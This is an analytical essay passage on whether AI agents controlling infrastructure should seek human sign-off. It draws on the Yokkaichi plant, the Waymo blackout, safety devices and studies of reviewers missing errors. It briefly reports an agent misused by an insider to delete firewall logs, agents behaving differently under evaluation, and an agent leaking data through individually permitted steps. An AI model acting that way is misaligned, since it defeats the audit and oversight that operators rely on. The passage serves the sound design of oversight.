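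Tampering makes an agent's good record less informative, because an error rate describes the situations that happened to arise, while an attacker looks for one that makes the agent fail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent with broad permission to install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records of network traffic that investigators might need. Narrower permissions would have made this less likely, however many updates the agent had installed correctly before.

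A faulty update can also cause the same mistake across a whole fleet. Fleets accumulate experience quickly, but 500 copies of one model share any flaw it has, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the model is sound.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved both a sensor fault and a design flaw shared across the fleet, although the flight-control software responsible, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), contained no AI. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, false readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded every 737 MAX because they all had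 the same design.

MCAS did what its designers had programmed it to do, so counting how often it departed from its instructions would have found no errors. One failure was in how Boeing set the software's limits. In an early safety analysis, Boeing assumed that the software could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. The final version could move it by 2.5 degrees, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

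MCAS supports the worry in premise 1, that automatic local action can kill people in ways its designers did not foresee, but Boeing's repair did not require pilots to approve each movement. The revised software compares two sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It acts only once each time the readings show a high nose angle, and it cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

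### An AI in control of a chemical plant

The best evidence against premise 1 comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant purifies the butadiene in a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. Conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

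Yokogawa, which later supplied the agents at the Fadhili gas plant, began work with the plant's staff in August 2020. Its AI uses reinforcement learning, like the Fadhili agents, and sets the two valves directly. The companies introduced it in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, and the AI learned on that instead of on the real column.
2. They reviewed its control actions, safety and likely energy savings. If they could not explain its behaviour, they sent it back for more training.
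3. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommended settings and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
4. The AI then took direct control, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could switch the AI off and return to normal control.

The first continuous run lasted 35 days (840 hours), from January 17 to February 21, 2022. No operator had to take over, and the column produced nothing below specification. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control and that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. Control Global reported that by 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

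At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the AI would make 3,360 in 35 days. If operators had signed off on each one, the AI would have saved them little work, and they might have rejected good decisions. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators called him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

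All of this evidence comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The companies' accounts also differ on whether the model changed. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same control model remained in use after the plant's maintenance, but its later account describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022. If the later account is right, the four-year record belongs to a different model from the one that completed the 35-day run.

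Even a perfect record is limited evidence of reliability. If failures occur at a constant rate, then after *T* hours without one we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*T*. For 840 hours, the upper limit is one failure every 280 hours, or about 12 days. For four years of continuous running, roughly 35,000 hours, it is one failure every 16 months. That rate could be acceptable if a failure meant a batch of impure butadiene, but not if it meant a fire, so the interlocks have to provide the rest of the protection. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

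A defender of the four premises could reasonably reply that Yokkaichi is not a counterexample, because the limits and interlocks kept any single valve movement from being consequential. But that reply makes the argument apply to fewer actions. If engineers can make an action less consequential by limiting it, they have an alternative to asking for approval. A buyer can also learn little about language models from this case, because the AI had one task, two valves and a numerical target. Premise 1 is false as a claim about all local AI, but it remains a sensible assumption about a language-model agent that nobody has tested on the task in question.

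### What evidence would justify letting an agent act alone

The evidence has to be about a specific action at a specific site, since a model that works perfectly with one tool can be useless with another. For valve 3, the engineers should test the exact compressed model, hardware and software that the station will use, and repeat the tests whenever any of them changes. They should count the bad commands that the limits block separately from those that get through, because only the ones that get through can move the valve.

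Tests should include failures that rarely occur in normal operation. The engineers could freeze one pressure sensor's reading, make another's drift slowly, and plant a false instruction in a maintenance note. Tests alone are not enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents based on language models may behave differently when they are being evaluated. A trial period like the one at Yokkaichi, in which operators enter the agent's settings by hand, adds evidence from real conditions while a person still controls each action.

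The number of cases needed to show that the agent is reliable depends on how much harm an error would cause. With the figures used earlier, the agent needs an error rate below 0.5% before it can open the valve without asking. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 600 representative cases without an error. An agent that adjusts pump speed every 15 minutes makes 600 decisions in just over six days, but the engineers should spread the sample across the year because demand in one week of April is a poor guide to demand in August. If wide valve openings are needed ten times a year, collecting 600 cases would take 60 years.

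Tighter limits on the agent can make up for some of the missing evidence. Suppose the utility caps the opening and the volume released, so that a mistake costs £1,000 instead of £20,000. If asking still costs £50 and the operator would still catch half of the mistakes, the acceptable error rate rises to 10%. About 30 cases without an error would then be enough, and the station could collect that many in three years. A simulator could supply cases faster, but only for the kinds of emergency its builders anticipated.

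An opening to 60% puts £20,000 at stake and comes up ten times a year, so the station cannot build up an adequate record in the agent's working life. Unless engineers can prove that the limits keep the harm small, the agent should ask the operator first. Asking helps only if she can answer before the main bursts.

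## Whether there is time to ask and someone to answer

The second premise of the argument for human approval of every consequential action is that there is time to ask and someone to answer. A water main may take half an hour to reach a dangerous pressure, but a short circuit on a power line can throw nearby generators out of step in a fraction of a second. Engineers automated decisions in the fastest emergencies long before AI agents existed.

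### Devices that act before a person could

A person waiting for a light can press a button about a quarter of a second after it comes on. Working out what an unexpected alarm means takes far longer. Nuclear engineers in several countries therefore follow a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must keep a reactor safe for the first half hour of an accident without relying on the operators. The figures below are typical values for devices that have much less time or need decisions much more often.

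| Device | Action | Time available | What a person would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid protection relay | Disconnects a line with a short circuit | About 0.1 seconds | 0.25 seconds to press a button, minutes to diagnose the fault |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes before a collision | About 1 second | About 1.5 seconds to start braking when surprised |
| Implanted defibrillator | Shocks the heart back into rhythm | Seconds to a few minutes | Several minutes for an ambulance to arrive |
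| Automated insulin delivery | Adjusts the insulin dose | Often tens of minutes | A minute or so, up to 288 times a day |

A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a short circuit. On a 60-hertz grid, a fast relay detects the fault within about one cycle, or 17 milliseconds. The breaker interrupts the current two or three cycles later, before even an operator with a finger on the button could react.

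Automatic braking systems have slightly longer to act. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking. If a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead, a system that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops the car with about 3 metres to spare. A surprised driver covers 21 metres before touching the brake, and hits the pedestrian at full speed. Asking someone elsewhere would take longer still. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way between the company's robotaxis and its US assistance centres. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 4 metres while the question and answer crossed the network, not counting the time the person needed to decide.

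An implanted defibrillator treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. The patient passes out within about 15 seconds, so they cannot approve the shock. Without CPR, the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for each minute the shock is delayed.

Defibrillators also treat people who don't need it. The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested whether waiting longer or treating only faster heart rates would help. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. In the conventional group, the device treated heart rates of 170 to 199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds. In the second group it waited 60 seconds at those rates, and in the third it treated only rates of 200 or more. Both changes cut the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by more than 75%, because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. In the conventional group 6.6% of patients died, compared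 with 3.2% in the group with the higher threshold. The death rate in the delayed group was 4.1%, but its difference from the conventional group could have been due to chance. Waiting can therefore make an automatic action safer even when nobody uses the time to approve it.

Automated insulin delivery leaves more time to ask. A sensor reports the patient's blood sugar every five minutes, and software adjusts an insulin pump. Blood sugar usually changes slowly enough for the patient to approve a dose, but a request with every reading would mean 288 requests a day, 96 of them during eight hours of sleep.

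In the International Diabetes Closed Loop trial, published in 2019, 168 people with type 1 diabetes spent six months using either an automated insulin system or a pump and sensor whose doses they managed themselves. The automated group's share of time in the target blood sugar range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent slightly less time with low blood sugar. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, though one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The automation was only partial, because participants still had to tell the system about meals.

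### What the precedent does not cover

These devices already take life-and-death action without sign-off, and they show that some local machines should. But most of them follow narrow, tested logic that people approved in advance. For example, a relay can open its breaker, and a defibrillator can treat a heart rhythm. Automatic braking is closest to modern AI because many systems use neural networks to recognise pedestrians, but its only action is to brake. A general-purpose agent chooses among many actions, in situations that nobody has listed or tested.

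Even narrow logic can fail in conditions its designers did not expect. On August 14, 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a major power line because the line's high current and low voltage resembled a distant short circuit. There was no short circuit, and the disconnection set off a cascade that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

Speed is also a weaker argument for language-model agents than it seems. The gas-plant assistant took seconds to answer, so, like a person, it was too slow to replace a relay or an emergency brake. Speed is a reason to use such an agent only when the problem can wait several seconds but not the minutes a person might take. Even then, a simple controller may do the job better.

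A robotaxi is an edge agent that has to brake for a pedestrian without asking anyone, but it can stop at an unfamiliar junction and ask for help. Hundreds of cars may need to ask on the same evening, as a power failure in December 2025 showed.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves using onboard computers. When a car's software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a question to a human remote assistant, and it can use or reject the answer. The assistants do not steer the cars or watch them continuously.

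On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and waited for the reply. Waymo had added this check as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

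The check also seemed to work for the first few hours of this outage. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which authorizes robotaxi passenger services, that some signals had failed by noon but that requests did not far exceed their usual volume until about 5 p.m. Answers then slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

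Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car, and drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted stops as cars when it described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo noted that its count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. It did not say how many cars were waiting for an answer, which would be the best measure of how much harm the confirmation check did. A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

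The city's evidence is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments as well. Fire department records identify three incidents:

- At about 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other crews could get through.
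- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on its way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:43 p.m., a dispatcher called Waymo because a car was blocking a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Ten minutes later the dispatcher was still on hold.

The first incident came well before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote assistants may not explain it. The city also counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle. The largest share of reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because cancelling new rides does not clear cars already blocking intersections. SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records were not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars and that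 this effect is hard to separate from the blackout's. It also believes busy staff left many incidents unreported.

People had trouble getting answers too. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The remote assistants and the hotline were separate services, but the same event overloaded both.

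CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different cause, reporting that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of automated driving, considered that possibility soon after the event in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account supports an overloaded queue, but the company has an interest in how people understand the event and has not published the request data. Lost connections could have added to the delay.

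Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. By its own timeline, the company suspended service almost an hour after requests surged.

### What has changed since

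Most of Waymo's technical changes reduce how often its cars request confirmation. By the end of January 2026, the company could mark an area as blacked out, giving the cars more context so that they send fewer requests about dead signals. In effect, one decision about an area replaces many separate confirmations. Waymo had also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests so that staff can respond sooner.

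At a city hearing in March, Waymo described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA. KQED reported that the company would not say how many staff it had added for surges. It also would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software.

California's new autonomous vehicle rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. These emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The 30-second limit doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves, so a company could comply and still leave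 cars waiting at intersections.

In August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that CPUC staff had first asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo's fleet has since passed 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Fast Company.

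On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco again. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Marking an area as blacked out does not help cars in a flood. Once Waymo has seen a problem, it can remove the need for cars to ask about it, but it still needs a plan for the next event that confuses many cars at once.

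### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, which may be enough when cars have problems independently, but in a blackout hundreds of them have the same problem at once.

Nobody outside the driverless-vehicle companies can calculate how many remote assistants they need. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Hypothetical numbers can still show how the problem grows.

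Suppose ten reviewers each handle 30 requests an hour, so together they clear 300. If a storm raises demand to 800 an hour, the backlog grows by 500 an hour. After one hour, a new request joins a queue of 500 and waits 1 hour and 40 minutes. After two hours, the wait is 3 hours and 20 minutes.

The delay continues after the storm ends. If demand drops to 200 requests an hour after the first hour, reviewers who can handle 300 an hour need five more hours to clear the backlog of 500. Waiting can also create more work, because a car stuck at an intersection may block other cars, which then send their own requests for help.

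Long waits begin even before demand exceeds capacity, because requests arrive in bunches. Suppose ten reviewers can together handle 300 requests an hour. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and varying handling times, gives an average wait of about 25 seconds at 240 requests an hour and more than five minutes at 290. A company that judges its staffing by normal days may not notice how close it is to long delays.

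The company would need at least 27 reviewers to keep up with 800 requests an hour, and 17 of them would have little to do on a normal day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A water company could train engineers from other departments to help during storms, though they would need practice before they could judge requests from an unfamiliar station.

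The company can also reduce the number of requests. If 600 of the 800 concern the same power failure, one qualified person might answer them together by approving a temporary rule, leaving 200 for individual review. This is quicker but riskier, because an error in the rule affects every site. Sorting by urgency gets the most urgent requests answered sooner but doesn't shorten the queue. The software should also delete requests that no longer need an answer. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve most requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*.

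### When asking is worth the wait

With delay included, the earlier test for whether approval is worth its cost becomes:

*e* × *c* × *L* > expected waiting cost

As before, *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *L* the loss from an error.

Suppose an agent at a chemical plant proposes to divert a batch to another tank, and there is a 2% chance that this is a mistake. The reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes, and each would cost $500,000. Asking the reviewer therefore saves 2% × 60% × $500,000 = $6,000 on average. If every minute of delay costs $400, asking is worthwhile for waits of up to 15 minutes.

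Reviewers can also refuse actions that were right. If *r* is the share of correct actions they refuse and *R* is the cost of each refusal, the rule becomes:

*e* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *r* × *R* > expected waiting cost

If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of correct actions, and each wrongful refusal costs $40,000, the expected cost is 98% × 5% × $40,000 = $1,960 per request. This reduces the benefit of asking to $4,040 and the longest worthwhile wait to about 10 minutes. Wrongful refusals matter most when the agent is usually right, because nearly every request could then lead the reviewer to block a correct action.

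This calculation must use the wait the agent faces now. The plant's reviewer may answer in two minutes on a quiet afternoon, but with the storm backlog the wait would be 100 minutes and cost $40,000, far more than the reviewer's judgement is worth. The software that manages the queue should therefore give the agent an estimate of the current wait. Otherwise the agent may keep adding requests that the reviewer cannot answer in time.

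The engineers also need to know how often answers come too late, which the average wait does not show. Suppose the reviewer answers in 2 minutes nine times out of ten and in 40 minutes the tenth time. The average is 5.8 minutes, well within the 10-minute limit. But if the batch overheats after 30 minutes and ruins a $100,000 vessel, the one-in-ten chance of a late answer adds $10,000 to the expected cost of asking. Asking is then no longer worthwhile unless the plant can cool the batch while it waits.

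Averages are even less useful for catastrophic losses. Suppose an action has a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing a $50 million explosion. The expected loss is $1,000, so a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves $600 on average, enough to justify waiting only 90 seconds. But although a company worth $20 million would usually lose nothing, a single explosion would bankrupt it, and the deaths of its workers can't be averaged out over the times when nothing went wrong.

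The risk also accumulates with repetition. If 1,000 sites each take this action 50 times a year, the probability of at least one explosion in the year is about 63%, assuming the sites fail independently. Engineers can't confirm the 1-in-50,000 estimate from the agent's record, because that would take about 150,000 cases without an explosion. For such actions, they should first limit the worst possible loss with a physical barrier or an interlock. If they can't, they should either require sign-off, however small its average benefit looks, or take the action away from the agent. When waiting for sign-off could itself cause the catastrophe, the plant instead needs a tested automatic response, like those in the relay and the defibrillator.

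### Buying time before acting

If waiting would do too much harm, the agent may still have a better option than carrying out its proposal. Scerri and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-step plan, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. Some steps pass the decision from the agent to a person, from one person to another, or back to the agent. Others gain time, as when the research group's assistants postponed meetings.

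For valve 3, suppose the opening is already at its 40% limit, and the pressure is 6.2 bar and rising by 0.05 bar a minute. The old logic controller takes over at 7 bar, so the agent has 16 minutes. Its strategy might be:

1. Ask the night operator to approve an opening of 60%, and wait four minutes.
2. If there is no answer, slow the pumps. The pressure has reached 6.4 bar by then, and if slower pumping cuts the rise to 0.02 bar a minute, there are another 30 minutes before it reaches 7 bar.
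3. Ask the on-call engineer as well as the operator.
4. If nobody has answered by 7 bar, hand over to the logic controller, which follows its fixed rule.

Slowing the pumps extends the time for someone to answer from 16 minutes to 34. If this raises the chance of a reply from 70% to 90%, and a person's decision is worth £6,000 more than the automatic response, the extra time is worth 20% × £6,000 = £1,200. The utility should slow the pumps if the resulting low water pressure upstairs in people's homes costs less than that.

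The best order of steps can change from night to night. Scerri and colleagues choose it with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made in sequence under uncertainty. For the pumping station, engineers would list the possible situations, described by details such as the pressure, the pump speed, whom the agent has asked and how long ago. They would then estimate how likely each step is to lead to each new situation, and how bad the consequences would be. The calculation finds, for each situation, the step with the best expected result. Engineers can run it beforehand and store the answers as a table in the cabinet, where the chief engineer can inspect them and the agent can use them without a network connection.

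The table depends on accurate estimates. Reply times recorded on quiet nights would lead the agent to underestimate the wait during a storm, when every station is sending requests to the same operator. The engineers could prepare a second table for storms, with longer reply times and earlier use of the pumps.

To wait for help, a robotaxi usually has to pull over where it won't block traffic. Smith argues that a car has not reached an acceptable resting state if it pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to pull over if help doesn't come in time, but his office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without guidance. The pumping station's agent must likewise be able to slow the pumps without guidance, so the station's engineers should test this with the network disconnected.

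## Whether the person who approves catches the errors

Even if the operator at the waterworks answers within two minutes, her answer makes the station safer only if she would refuse a bad request. The third premise of the argument for human approval of every consequential action is that she would. The calculations so far have assumed that a reviewer catches half or 60% of an agent's errors.

Older experiments give little reason to be confident that a person will catch an AI's errors. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The pairs did better than the person alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A sign-off can still be useful, because a utility only needs the agent and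 the operator together to do better than the agent alone. These experiments predate today's agents, but researchers have since tested people who check what an agent has done or proposes to do.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can affect even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

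The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct an AI that discriminates. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. In its own account, the Commission concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

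The 55% figure is hard to interpret, because someone who ignored the advice would still agree with it some of the time. An earlier account by EU Policy Lab (2024) said the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". A sign-off is supposed to single out biased advice for rejection, and the professionals did not do this, whether they followed the advice or ignored it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. If the operator can approve a valve opening with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the utility should expect fewer refusals.

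*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, points out that many experiments that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, or gave experts a task unlike their own work. When experts did realistic tasks, the bias was much weaker or absent. A practised operator may therefore do better than the online workers did. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so a utility cannot rely on expertise alone.

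### Too many requests

The largest test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for approval before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

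A high approval rate may only mean that most requests were sound. If one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. To measure how well people review, an experimenter has to include requests known to be bad and count how many of those the reviewers refuse.

Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers requests to approve or refuse. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

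The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic check to replace most approvals. An operator whose mistake could flood a street would probably be more careful than the testers behind the 13.6% figure.

However, developers report similar habits in their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, the figure was 61%. For six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often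 than the others. The sample was not representative. The answers are also self-reports, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

Approval requests can become so annoying that users turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without asking.

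Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. A plan comes up less often and is easier to judge than a line of code. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

### Rare errors and fading skills

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a well-established finding that people watching for a signal detect it less reliably the rarer it is and the longer they watch. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 16% of targets when one image in ten contained a target, and 30% when one in 100 did.

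If those rates held for sign-offs, the reviewer would catch a smaller share of the agent's errors as the agent improved. Suppose an improvement cuts the agent's errors from 100 per 1,000 requests to 10. The operator would miss 16 of the 100 before the improvement and 3 of the 10 after it. The station would still be safer overall, because fewer errors would get past her.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch errors that trigger no warning. Each of 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator's confidence in her approval is therefore poor evidence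 that it was right.

An obvious failure made participants more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task whose code visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Skill also matters. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. A person who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing that work. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one user said "my coding skills are getting rusty". *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a general pattern in which more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at noticing and handling failures. An operator who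 has not relieved the pressure by hand for two years may no longer know how far to open the valve.

### What the request leaves out

A careful, skilled operator can still approve a bad action if the request omits what makes it bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the violation only if they know what the agent did earlier. At the waterworks, a request to open valve 3 might look sensible unless the operator knows that the agent recalibrated the pressure sensor an hour before.

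Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged six acceptable requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
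| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, reorganising them reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were bad, so they had more reason to be suspicious than an operator who sees one bad request in 100.

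A clearer screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used both this display and an ordinary one to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. Their accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much in such a small study. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. Some participants accepted answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. An operator could make the same mistake by approving a well-argued request based on a faulty sensor.

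### The missing evidence from control rooms

No published experiment appears to have tested whether control-room operators catch the errors of an AI agent that asks for their approval. The closest work concerns AI that advises operators instead of asking them to approve its own commands. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a study of 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They were divided into four groups that received different kinds of support, and one group had an AI system that advised them on handling problems.

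Developers have begun to build agents for power-grid operators, but *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) only outlines how to evaluate such agents. Its agents run simulations and summarise the results but do not control the grid.

The waterworks therefore has to draw on studies of programmers, radiologists and volunteers. Its operator may catch more errors than they did, because she knows the station better than a tester knows an unfamiliar program and can compare the agent's request with the flow meter. But she may catch fewer if she is alone at 2:10 in the morning with other alarms sounding, so the utility should measure how many errors its own operators catch.

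### Methods that improve review

The simplest improvement is to send the operator fewer requests. Limits in code can block forbidden actions, advance approval can cover routine ones, and a second program can screen the rest. In Anthropic's test, its automatic check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed. Adding their review to the check would have raised the total caught to 943, or 89.6%, a gain of less than one percentage point.

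This result does not justify removing the operator. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17% of them. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The check also relies on a large language model, which the computer in the station's cabinet may not be able to run. A local check would have to use simpler rules or a smaller model, and the utility would have to test it separately.

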